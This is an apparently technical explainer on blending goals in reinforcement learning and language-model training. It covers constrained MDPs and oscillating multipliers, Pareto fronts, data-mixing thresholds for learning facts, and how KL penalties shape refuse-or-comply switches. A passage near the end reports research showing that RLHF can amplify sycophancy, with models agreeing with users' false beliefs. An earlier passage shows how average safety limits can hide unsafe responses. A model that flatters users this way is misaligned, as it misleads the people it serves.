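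With multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, each step is worth 1 in R0, λ₁ in R1 and λ₂ in R2. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to R0 every second step, so it spends only half its time in R1 and R2 together, but two-thirds is required. If λ₁ is above 1 and above λ₂, the best policy stays in R1 forever, and if λ₂ is above 1 and above λ₁, it stays in R2. The required policy ties for best only when both multipliers are exactly 1, which puts one-third of the total weight on each reward. Every region is then worth the same, so every policy ties, including those that fail the requirements. So no linear combination of the three rewards makes the required policy the unique best choice.

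*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she plays, even rock every time. But if Bob can respond to her strategy, she can avoid losing on average only by playing each move a third of the time too. Similarly, always moving is an optimal policy when λ = 1, but it stops being optimal once the multiplier responds to the broken requirement.

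### Why the multiplier swings, and how to use the swing

Most multiplier methods make this adjustment automatically, raising λ when the policy misses its target and lowering it when the policy exceeds it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues update λ₁ by the rule

$$\lambda_1 \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\ \lambda_1 - \eta\left(\text{share of time in R1} - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)\right\}$$

where η sets how fast the multiplier moves. They used η = 0.5 and updated it after every 10 steps. Ten steps spent outside R1 raise λ₁ by about 0.17, and ten steps inside lower it by about 0.33. The rises and falls balance only if the agent spends a third of its time in R1, so the long-run average comes out right. But whenever λ₁ crosses the critical value, the policy jumps. In their run of 1,000 updates, the probability of staying in R1 switched between 0 and 1, and the agent never hit the one-third target in any single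 period.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the whole sequence of actions meets every requirement in the long run and nearly achieves the best possible score on the main goal. The proof does not apply to any single policy in the sequence. If the developer stops training and keeps the latest policy, the result depends on when training stopped. Two runs with the same settings could produce one agent that never leaves R1 and another that never stays there.

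Ordinary training makes the swings wider because the policy takes time to learn each new behavior. In a run with 400,000 updates, λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. Meanwhile λ₁ kept rising, so the agent missed its target for longer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a remedy from engineering that makes the multiplier also respond to the violation's current size and rate of change. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty on the square of the violation. This can help with both the tie and the swings, because a policy that misses its target then scores worse than one that meets it. The same paper reports that oscillation gets worse when a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state.

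Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep the swings and use them. They add the multipliers to the state, so the agent's actions can depend on them. The agent trains on many values of the multipliers and learns the best policy for each. After training, the policy stays fixed, but the multipliers keep changing according to the same rule. Each multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement. When λ₁ gets high enough, the agent goes to R1 and makes up the missed time.

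An agent can use memory instead of randomizing. If it repeats the loop R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, it also spends a third of its time in each region, but it has to know where it is in the loop. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested their method in a larger patrol with four regions that needed at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time. The agent met every requirement in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The policy still changes abruptly with the multipliers, but the changes now produce the required average.

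The drawback of any policy that depends on its past rewards is that the agent still needs to know its rewards after training, as Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. In their example, the first step gives 4 points on one of two goals at random, and the second lets the agent add 4 points to either. Only the lower of the two totals counts. An agent that sees its first reward always finishes with 4, while one that doesn't see it finishes with 0 in half its episodes and averages 2. A learned reward model can sometimes replace the real reward, but here it would predict an average of 2 points on each goal, so the agent still couldn't tell which goal had received the points. A chatbot that used this method would need a reliable safety score for its live responses.

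A developer could instead average all the policies that training passed through, which gives the right mixture without any multipliers after training. Averaging policies is different from averaging their parameters. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical to store every version of the network, and finding a single network that behaves like the average is also hard.

### What an average conceals

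The coin toss between A and C averages 5 points on each goal, but no single response scores 5 on either. Similarly, a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer half the time and refuses the other half can match the average helpfulness and safety of one that always gives a moderate answer. Whether the two chatbots are equally good depends on what the average is used for.

Roijers and colleagues argue that averages are appropriate when the same user runs a policy many times and the rewards accumulate. In Space Traders, a company might want the fastest deliveries with at least an 88% success rate. The best deterministic policy takes the pirate route out and the slow route back, with a 90% success rate and an average time of 14.5. Vamplew and colleagues show that randomly choosing between two other policies does better. The ship teleports out and takes the slow route back on 65% of trips, and takes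 the slow route both ways on the rest, for a 90.25% success rate and an average time of 13.2. A company with thousands of shipments might accept that, but someone sending a single shipment might not want a random draw to decide how much risk it runs.

If each episode serves a different person, Roijers and colleagues recommend scoring each outcome and then averaging the scores. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) says this order matters when developers care about risk, fairness, or anything else that two averages can't capture. Randomizing can also be hard to justify to the people it affects. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises the problem of accountability when a die roll determines what a customer sees, and Grand-Clément mentions that a randomly chosen medical treatment is difficult to explain.

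Scoring each response before averaging can make the compromise B the best choice again. Under the Tchebycheff rule at w = 0.5, the fair coin's average outcome has a largest weighted shortfall of 2.5, which is better than B's 3. But if the developer applies the rule to each response separately, A and C each have a shortfall of 5, so the coin averages 5 and B is better. B is then the best choice for every w between 0.375 and 0.625. The best policy still jumps at those two weights, because an average of individual scores is again linear in the policy's probabilities, but each jump is now to or from a moderate response.

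An average can also hide unsafe responses from a deterministic policy, because safe responses to some prompts can offset unsafe responses to others. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a model to be helpful while keeping its average harm below a limit. Its first formulation required every response to be safe, but that is hard to guarantee, so the method limits the average instead. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the offsetting that this allows "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. For example, if a response counts as safe when its cost is zero or less, a model whose two responses have costs of −10 and 5 passes with an average of −2.5, even though one of them is unsafe.

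Peng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with Safe RLHF and found that its average cost was −6.92, well within the limit, but the cost model still rated 23% of its responses unsafe. Their alternative penalizes only costs above zero, so extra caution on one prompt can't offset an unsafe response to another. The clearest comparison is on Alpaca-7B, where the two methods reached similar average costs of −12.50 and −13.85. The share of unsafe responses was 9.4% with Safe RLHF and 3.9% with the new penalty. On Llama, the new penalty cut the unsafe share to 8.5%, but it also lowered the average cost to −12.43, so some of that gain may come from greater caution overall.

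The same problem affects sweeps over the reward weight w. If average safety falls steadily as w rises, the model may be giving gradually more detailed answers, or it may be switching from refusals to full answers on one prompt after another. To tell these apart, a researcher has to look at the distribution of scores at each weight and at repeated responses to the same prompt.

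## Why would one neural network be unable to blend two goals?

Choosing between two behaviors by coin toss fills a dent in the front with a straight line. For networks that make predictions, averaging the predictions seems to work better. Suppose network A gives the correct next word a probability of 90% in French text and 10% in computer code, and network B does the reverse. The standard training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so each network has a loss of 0.15 bits per word on its good subject and 3.32 bits on its bad one. Choosing between the networks by coin toss gives an average loss of 1.74 bits per word on each subject. Averaging their probabilities gives the correct word a probability of 50% on both subjects, which reduces the loss to 1 bit.

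The averaged prediction does better because this loss is convex in the network's outputs, so its loss is never more than the average of the two networks' losses. If developers could always get the averaged network, no front measured in such losses would have a dent. But computing the average requires both networks, which doubles the number of parameters. A single network of the original size may have no parameter setting that produces the same predictions. A dent can therefore come from the network's limited size, even if the losses are convex in its outputs.

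In the extreme case, each goal needs a circuit that takes up the whole network, and a partial circuit is useless. The network can then achieve only one of the goals, and dividing its capacity between them would leave it unable to achieve either.

### Three tasks and one hidden unit

In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) worked out when weighted sums fail in a simple kind of network. The network turns each input into a few internal numbers, called hidden units, shared by all tasks. To make a prediction for a task, it multiplies those numbers by weights specific to that task and adds the results. If there are at least as many hidden units as tasks, the network can do as well on each task as it would on that task alone, but with fewer, it has to trade performance on one task against another.

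If a network has three tasks and one hidden unit, and the ideal predictions for any two tasks have a correlation of −0.2, a hidden unit that serves all three equally can capture 36% of what there is to predict in each. A unit that specializes in one task captures 80% of that task and 20% of each of the others. No network beats the balanced one on every task, so the balanced network is on the Pareto front. Its weighted score is always 0.36. A network that specializes in the task with the largest weight scores at least 0.4, because that weight is at least one-third, so no set of task weights selects the balanced network.

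The signs of the correlations between tasks cause the difficulty. Each task can use the hidden unit's value as it is or reverse its sign, so two negatively correlated tasks can share a unit if one of them reverses it. When three tasks all conflict, reversing one reconciles it with the other two, but those two still conflict with each other. Each choice of which tasks to reverse gives a separate smooth surface of outcomes, and k tasks give $2^{k-1}$ surfaces. The balanced network lies in a valley where three of these surfaces meet. A weighted sum can select a point on a smooth surface only if the weights match the slope there, and no weights can match every slope where surfaces with different slopes cross. Hu and colleagues call this "gradient disagreement".

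The paper's illustration uses a stronger conflict, with correlations of about −0.44, and it doesn't quite work. With the listed numbers, the balanced network captures only 22% of each task, and another network does better on all three, capturing 69% of one and 28% of each of the others. When all three correlations are equal and negative, the balanced network is on the front only if they are no more negative than −1/3. The theorem does not depend on the illustration.

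According to the theorem, a weighted sum can reach the whole front with one hidden unit if some choice of reversals leaves no two tasks negatively correlated. With one fewer hidden unit than tasks, a similar condition applies to the inverse of the correlation matrix. Hu and colleagues prove that these conditions are also necessary under some assumptions about the front's shape, which they don't need for three tasks. They did not analyze widths between these two.

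This kind of failure requires at least three tasks, because with two, reversing one always prevents it. It quickly becomes hard to avoid as tasks are added. If each correlation were positive or negative at random, the one-unit condition would hold half the time for three tasks, but only once in 32,768 cases for seven.

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on three torques from a robotics dataset, trying 100,000 random sets of task weights with a network that had one hidden unit. The results clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, leaving much of the middle empty. Two versions of the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which searches for steps that improve every task at once, reached the middle. But each gave only one solution, so neither lets a developer choose among the compromises there.

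### When there is enough room

In this theory, the front shrinks to a single point once there are as many hidden units as tasks, and any positive weights then reach that point. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary nonlinear networks. If the number of hidden units equals the number of tasks times the number of training examples, some setting of the parameters fits every training label exactly. For two tasks and a million examples, that means two million hidden units. The result covers only the training data.

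It also assumes that each task has its own output. A chatbot gives one response to a prompt, and that response determines both how helpful and how safe it is. Making the network wider can give it enough capacity for both goals, but the chatbot still can't both refuse and answer the same prompt.

Practical tests have mostly favored weighted sums. In 2022, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese. They set the weights by sampling. If a share w of the training examples is French and the rest is Chinese, the expected loss is

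$$w \times L_{\text{French}} + (1-w) \times L_{\text{Chinese}}$$

so the proportions of the data are the weights. They varied the French share from 10% to 90% and compared the results with five specialized methods that adjust the balance during training. Every specialized method landed on the curve that the fixed proportions had already traced. Making the model deeper, from 120 million to 187 million parameters, improved the whole curve.

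This involves only two tasks, where Hu and colleagues' theory predicts no failure, so it doesn't contradict them. It also can't rule out a dent that none of the specialized methods reached.

Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi tested more than two tasks in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023). They trained image classifiers on six kinds of pictures, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. For a small network, tuned weights gave an average accuracy of 48.0%, compared with 46.8% for equal weights and 45.1% for the best specialized method. On eight tasks about faces, the best tuned weights and the best specialized methods performed about equally. Royer and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums miss the dented parts of a front but say they did not find this a problem in practice.

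Average accuracy is a poor test of that because it is a weighted sum too, so a method would not score higher for finding a compromise inside a dent. In the six-domain test, the tuned weights raised accuracy on photographs from 55.6% to 60.4% but lowered it on infographics, already the weakest domain, from 20.5% to 19.5%. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several other large studies in which weighted sums matched or beat the specialized methods.

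### Hidden biographies

Choosing the proportions of datasets in a language model's training mix means choosing the weights in a weighted sum. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that a small change in these proportions can determine whether a model learns a dataset at all.

The researchers invented people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A five-sentence biography states these facts, with wording and order that vary each time the model reads it. To test a model, the researchers gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the sentence exactly, in this case with St. Louis. Biographies made up a share r of the training text, and the rest came from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages.

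The table shows the average accuracy over three runs for models with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with 320,000 biographies in the mixture. Random guessing gets about 0.4%.

| Share of biographies (r) | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 0.4% |
| 0.15 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

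Accuracy changed more sharply in a model with 410 million parameters trained with 1.28 million biographies, rising from almost nothing at r = 0.3 to 80% at r = 0.4. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed a similar threshold, but Gu and colleagues trained them on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, with far fewer biographies. When they fixed r and increased the model's size from 14 million to 410 million parameters, accuracy stayed near zero until a certain size, then climbed quickly past 60%. With a larger r, the climb began at a smaller size.

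The low scores persisted with much longer training. At r = 0.2, the researchers trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times as long, until it had processed each biography about 3,000 times, and it could still recall almost none of them. The threshold also appears in the loss, which reflects near misses, so it does not come from requiring exact answers. The researchers found similar thresholds for calculating the slope between two points and for finding the largest of 30 numbers.

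### The knapsack argument

The model had much more capacity than it needed to store the biographies. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate that language models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so this model could store about 140 million bits. The five facts about each person take about 46 bits, and the facts about everyone take about 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of the model's capacity.

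Gu and colleagues explain the result by comparing training to packing a knapsack, where the best strategy is to take whatever has the most value per unit of weight. They imagine an ideal learner that has a fixed capacity of M bits and minimizes its total loss. If p is how often each fact appears within the biographies, one more bit used for biographies lowers the total loss by r × p. One more bit used for web text lowers it by (1 − r) times the rate at which the web loss is still falling. Web text is so varied that there is always more to learn from it, but each extra bit helps less than the one before. The learner should therefore store only web text until the next bit would lower the total loss more if used for a biography, and then start storing biographies.

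All the biographies appear equally often, so they all become worth storing at nearly the same value of r. The paper's abstract says that the best allocation "can change discontinuously", but in its main example the change is continuous. There, the web loss follows a power law, $C + A/M^{\alpha}$. Every bit taken away from web text makes the next one more valuable, so r has to keep rising until the last biography fits. If the biographies need H bits, the ratio r/(1 − r) must grow between storing none and storing all of them by a factor of

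$$\left(\frac{M}{M-H}\right)^{\alpha+1}$$

With H at 15 million bits, M at 140 million and the researchers' measured α of about 0.283, that factor is about 1.15. If the first biographies became worth storing at r = 0.30, the last would become worth storing at about r = 0.33.

The front in this example therefore has no dent. It is nearly straight and stops abruptly at both ends, so as the reward weight varies, behavior stays flat, then changes steeply, then stays flat again. A true jump would require the web loss to fall at a constant rate over some range of capacity, which would make part of the front perfectly straight.

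The measured rise is much wider than the calculation suggests, probably in part because training was unfinished. Models at r = 0.3 reached 40% accuracy with longer training. Models at r = 0.25 needed more than 2.9 times as many steps to reach 40% as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher ratios.

The same theory predicts how the threshold depends on the model's size. For small r,

$$r_{\text{critical}} \propto \frac{1}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}$$

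so doubling a model's capacity should cut the critical ratio by a factor of about 2.4. To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different rates and found the lowest rate at which models of each size still learned them. The fitted exponent was 1.152 rather than the predicted 1.283, which means a factor of about 2.2 per doubling. They also looked at publicly available Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training data. Within each family, larger models again knew less popular facts, approximately following a power law.

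A developer who tests a mixture on a small model could therefore see no benefit from a dataset that a larger model would learn well. In Royer and colleagues' image experiments, by contrast, the ranking of different weights changed little with network size. But their networks covered a narrower range of sizes, and they learned every dataset.

### Two ways to cross the threshold

The formula suggests two ways for the model to learn more without raising r, both of which make each remaining fact appear more often. One is to throw away some of the data. With 1.28 million biographies and r = 0.2, the 410-million-parameter model scored 0.4%. The table shows the model's accuracy over the full set when Gu and colleagues kept only some of the biographies.

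| Biographies kept | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.4% |
| 62.5% | 1.2% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

Cutting the number of biographies from 800,000 to 720,000 raised accuracy from 1.2% to 39.8%. With a quarter of the biographies, the model learned over 90% of them. The added knowledge slightly lowered average accuracy on five general tests, from 56.8% with all the biographies to 56.3% with half of them.

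The other remedy is to add short versions of the facts. Gu and colleagues took Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people and condensed each one into a line with the name, birth date and occupation. They continued training an existing 410-million-parameter model with r fixed at 0.1. Adding enough of these lines to equal 10% of the original text roughly doubled how often each fact appeared, and the model learned about 4 times as many facts. At 30%, the facts appeared about 3 times as often and the model learned about 20 times as many. In both remedies, a modest change in frequency had a far larger effect on what the model knew, with r unchanged.

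### Smooth mixtures of uneven data

Facts in real datasets rarely all appear equally often. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, start from the same competition for capacity but assume that each domain contains skills ranging from very common to very rare. A model either learns a skill or doesn't, but a domain's skills cross their thresholds one after another as its share rises, so its loss falls smoothly. A refusal rate looks smooth for the same reason when prompts have different critical weights. In Dai and Zheng's simplest formula, with the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured for web text, doubling a small domain's share cuts the part of its loss due to limited capacity by only about 14%.

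The formula fits well. Dai and Zheng used results from 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different random mixture of 17 domains, and predicted the losses of models they had left out of the fit. The average error was 2.1%, or 1.5% with an extra term for the amount of data.

Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) provide evidence from a larger model in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*. Two of the three also worked on the biography experiments. They fitted a smooth formula to models with up to 7 billion parameters and used it to choose a mixture for one with 55 billion, of which about 1.2 billion are active at a time. This improved benchmark scores by up to 3% over earlier methods and halved the compute needed to find a mixture. But they derive the formula by assuming that the effective weight of each kind of data varies only slightly, so the formula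 is smooth partly by assumption.

A smooth average can also hide thresholds for individual facts. Gu and colleagues expect the overall change to be less visible in mixed real-world data, though a particular fact may still go unlearned if it is too rare. A visible abrupt change is therefore most likely when a dataset repeats many similar items at about the same rate, as the biographies do.

A rival explanation for such thresholds gives more weight to the training process than to the best use of capacity. Drawing on experiments with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, Dong (2026) argues in *The Kinetics of Training* that a circuit is almost useless until all its parts are in place, and that training has to find the last few together by chance. Removing one part typically left only 17% of the ability. When Dong raised the concentration of relevant data partway through training, the ability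 appeared in all 10 runs above a certain level and in none of the 12 below it.

The timing of the data also mattered. A model that first trained on other text for too long never learned the ability from a mixture that would have worked earlier. Resetting one set of its attention parameters made learning possible again in all six attempts. The model's size stayed the same throughout, so capacity alone can't explain the difference.

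Dong mostly studied abilities such as noticing repeated sequences rather than stored facts, so these results don't show that Gu and colleagues are wrong about the biographies. To separate the two explanations, researchers could teach a model the biographies at a high ratio and then continue training at a ratio below the threshold. If models fail to learn the biographies at low ratios because web text is a better use of their capacity, this model should gradually forget them. If models fail because the biographies are too hard to learn at those ratios, it should keep them, since Dong finds that completed circuits survive ordinary training.

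## How much does a penalty for leaving the starting model soften the switch?

Pretraining on a mixture of data doesn't penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty usually limits how far the model moves, so the best policy changes continuously as the reward weight w varies. How steeply it changes depends on the penalty's strength, β, and on the rewards.

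### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt. Let r(y) be the weighted reward of a response y, and let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives it. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each response starts with its original probability and gets multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

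*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives a short proof. If we solve the formula for r(y) and put the result into the training objective (average reward minus the penalty), the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only best policy.

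The formula divides every reward by β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. We therefore need to know the scale of the rewards to judge how closely a penalty with, for example, β = 0.05 keeps the model to the starting model.

To compare two responses, a and b, we can divide their probabilities, which cancels Z. Taking logarithms gives the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

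*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this equation to work out what a perfectly trained model would do. With two goals, the reward gap r(a) − r(b) is linear in w, so the log-odds are too. Their slope is Δ/β, where Δ is the change in the reward gap as w goes from 0 to 1.

If a and b are the only possible responses, the probability of a follows an S-shaped curve as w varies. For it to climb from 10% to 90%, the odds have to go from 1:9 to 9:1, which adds 2 log 9, or about 4.39, to the log-odds. So

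$$\text{transition width} = \frac{4.39\,\beta}{|\Delta|}$$

The formula also works for two groups of responses, such as all refusals and all full answers, as long as every response in a group earns the same rewards.

### From refusing to complying

Suppose a chatbot can comply with a borderline request or refuse it. Complying scores 1 point higher on helpfulness, refusing scores 1 point higher on safety, and the reference policy complies 1% of the time. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, complying leads by w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1 points. This lead goes from −1 to 1 as w goes from 0 to 1, so Δ = 2.

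Without a penalty, the best policy would switch from never complying to always complying at w = 0.5. The table shows how often the best policy complies when there is a penalty.

| Weight on helpfulness (w) | β = 0.05 | β = 0.005 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.51 | 1% | 36% |
| 0.52 | 2% | 97% |
| 0.55 | 7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.60 | 36% | over 99.9% |
| 0.65 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 0.70 | 97% | over 99.9% |

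At β = 0.05, the switch centers on w = 0.615 and has a width of 0.11. At β = 0.005, it centers on 0.511 and has a width of 0.011.

The reference policy affects where the switch happens but not how wide it is. The initial odds are 99 to 1 against complying, so complying needs a reward lead of 4.6β points to become as likely as not. At β = 0.05, the switch would center on 0.5 if the reference policy complied half the time and on 0.385 if it complied 99% of the time.

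A real chatbot answers many prompts, and its reference policy is more likely to comply with some than with others. If the rewards are the same on every prompt and reference compliance ranges from 1% to 99%, the midpoints of the switches range from 0.385 to 0.615 at β = 0.05, but only from 0.489 to 0.511 at β = 0.005. Lowering β makes the switch on each prompt steeper and brings the switches on different prompts closer together, so averaging over prompts smooths the overall refusal rate much less.

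Even when the switch is spread over a wide range of weights, the policy may not give moderate answers. Halfway through the switch, this chatbot complies half the time and refuses the other half. The vague overview scores 0.4 on both goals, while a refusal scores 0 and 1 and a full answer scores 1 and 0. If the overview is added as a third option and the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, then at w = 0.5 and β = 0.05 the best policy refuses 47% of the time, answers fully 47% of the time, and gives the overview only 6% of the time.

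No choice of w and β can raise the overview's share above a third. At every w, its weighted score is 0.4 and the reference policy's average score is about 0.47, and a response that scores below that average never becomes more common. So the penalty can soften the switch between two extremes without making the model favor a compromise that the weighted sum never ranks first.

These results assume the usual form of the penalty. If the developer swaps the two policies inside the KL divergence, the best policy follows a different formula, which GX-Chen and colleagues also derive. In the comply-or-refuse example at β = 0.05, the chatbot would reach 10% compliance at w = 0.525 and 90% at w = 0.747. The switch would be lopsided and twice as wide as with the usual penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues mention that some algorithms, including GRPO, may have estimated this version of the penalty by accident.

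### Changing β alone

A developer can also flip the behavior by changing the penalty strength β while keeping the reward weights fixed. At w = 0.55, complying scores 0.1 points higher. The best policy complies 7% of the time at β = 0.05, 60% at β = 0.02 and 99.6% at β = 0.01. Two teams with the same rewards, weights and starting model could therefore report nearly opposite behavior if one used a weaker penalty.

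Setting the log-odds to zero gives the value of β at which two responses are equally likely:

$$\beta = \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(b) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

In this example, the switch happens at β = 0.1/4.6, or about 0.022. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equation on a toy problem in which one response had a reward of 1 and another had 0.75, but the reference policy produced the worse one about 6.7 times as often. The equation predicts a switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's more likely response did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

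Behaviors that start out rare appear more abruptly as β falls. At w = 0.55, compliance rises from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.042 to 0.015, a factor of 2.8. If the reference policy complied only 0.01% of the time, β would need to fall only by a factor of 1.6 for the same rise. The reward gap changes the values of β where the rise occurs, but not the factor.

Copying β from another project is therefore risky. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calculates the β needed for 90% correct answers when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The required β is 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right 50% of the time.

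GX-Chen and colleagues propose a way to remove the reference policy's influence on the choice among good responses. They pick a common good response as an anchor and adjust the reward of each of the others by adding β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is than the anchor, so that all of them become equally likely. Adding a similar bonus for complying would move the midpoint of the chatbot's switch back to 0.5 for every β. The width would stay the same, so the developer would know where the switch was but would have to set w just as precisely.

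### Covariance divided by β

Most behaviors don't come in two types with fixed scores. Answers can have any length, for example, and two answers of the same length can earn different rewards. A more general rule covers any feature f that we can measure in a response:

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}[f] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,\; r_1 - r_2)}{\beta}$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two goals. The covariance is positive if responses with more of the feature tend to gain more reward when weight moves from the second goal to the first. The rule follows from differentiating the best policy with respect to w. A small increase in w changes the logarithm of each response's probability in proportion to its r₁ − r₂ minus the average, divided by β.

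For the comply-or-refuse chatbot, the right-hand side is 2p(1 − p)/β, where p is the probability of complying. At the midpoint with β = 0.05, raising w by 0.01 adds about 10 percentage points to the compliance rate. At w = 0.5, where the chatbot complies only 1% of the time, the same increase adds about 0.4 points. A model tested at only one weight can therefore seem insensitive to w even when a slightly higher w would change its behavior sharply.

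In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use covariance to explain why training on human feedback can make models agree more with users' false beliefs. If the penalty is strong, agreement becomes more common when agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. The change is small if the starting model already agrees almost always or almost never, because its responses then vary little in whether they agree.

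With a weaker penalty, the best policy can favor the group of responses with the lower average reward. The exact result compares the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ in the two groups, and this exponential gives more weight to the highest rewards as β falls. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 99% of agreeing responses score 0 and the remaining 1% score 1, so agreeing responses average only 0.01. If the reference policy agrees half the time, the best policy agrees only 17% of the time at β = 0.2. But at β = 0.05 it agrees more than 99% of the time, because it puts nearly all its probability on the rare agreeing responses that score 1.

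Shapira and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is possible. (Their β is the inverse of the β used here, so their large values mean a weak penalty.) A developer who weakened the penalty by lowering our β from 0.2 to 0.05 would see a flip that comparing average rewards had not predicted.

### How fast the outcome moves along the front

The same covariance gives the speed at which the model's outcome moves along the Pareto front. For a model that gives one response to a prompt, *SURF* derives

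$$v(w) = \frac{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}}{\beta}\;\mathrm{Var}(r_1-r_2)$$

where the variance is over the responses of the best policy at that w. The speed is the distance that the outcome travels on the plot of the two goals per unit change in w, with the KL penalty counted in both goals. The square root only varies between about 0.71 and 1, so most of the unevenness comes from the variance, which is largest where the model is divided between responses that favor different goals. At β = 0.05, the comply-or-refuse chatbot moves about 26 times as fast at w = 0.615 as at w = 0.5.

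*SURF* uses this speed to choose weights that give evenly spaced outcomes, and its language-model experiment shows how uneven the spacing can be otherwise. The experiment used a half-billion-parameter model trained to summarize Reddit posts, with one reward for summary quality and another for faithfulness to the facts. It kept β at 0.05 and compared six evenly spaced weights with six chosen by *SURF*'s method.

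With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighboring outcomes was 5.9 times the smallest. With the chosen weights, the ratio was 2.9, but its standard deviation across ten batches of 64 prompts was 5.35, so it is weak evidence on its own. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

Even the ratio of 5.9 is modest. At the same β, the comply-or-refuse chatbot would make nearly all of its change between w = 0.4 and w = 0.8, and the other gaps would be close to zero. Quality and faithfulness seem to have traded off unevenly but without an abrupt switch, although a test of only six weights could miss a narrow one. Two good qualities of a summary may also conflict much less than refusing and complying do.

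Averaging the parameters of the models from the two ends of the front, in varying proportions, avoids training a model at each weight. In the same experiment, this gave a gap ratio of 161, so intermediate parameters did not give evenly spaced intermediate behavior.

### Forecasting the effect of a changed reward

Raising w by 0.05 adds 0.05 × (r₁ − r₂) to the reward of every response. Changing the weight is therefore one way to edit the reward, so the covariance rule should forecast its effect from responses the developer collects before training. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts on edits that changed how much a reward model favored certain kinds of formatting.

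Wang and colleagues worked with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had already taught to format heavily. Its typical response had about 16 headers and bold phrases and about 15 list markers. They define a feature's price as the score a response loses when they delete that feature. They retrained the reward model with altered labels to raise or lower the prices of four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of resources. They also retrained a placebo reward model in the same way without changing the prices.

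Wang and colleagues tested eight combinations of reward-weight changes plus the placebo. They ran each from six starting policies for 200 steps at β = 0.005, for a total of 54 runs. Before the first run, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, scored them with the old and new reward models, and computed the covariance between each feature and the change in reward. They also fixed their analysis plan in advance.

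In two of the eight combinations, responses grew so long that 48% and 30% of them hit the length limit, compared with 2% to 3% under the placebo. The plan excluded such cases from the main analysis. In the other six, the covariance forecast got the direction right for all 20 formatting changes that it predicted consistently across the starting policies. It also explained 82% of the size of the changes in headers, list markers and length.

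A simpler forecast based on the new reward for each feature explained only 50%, and the difference was almost entirely in length. Responses with more headers tend to be longer, so a reward model that rewards headers more also rewards length more. The covariance captures this side effect because it uses the whole change in reward, while the list of per-feature rewards leaves it out. On length alone, the covariance explained 84% of the response and the per-feature rewards explained 7%.

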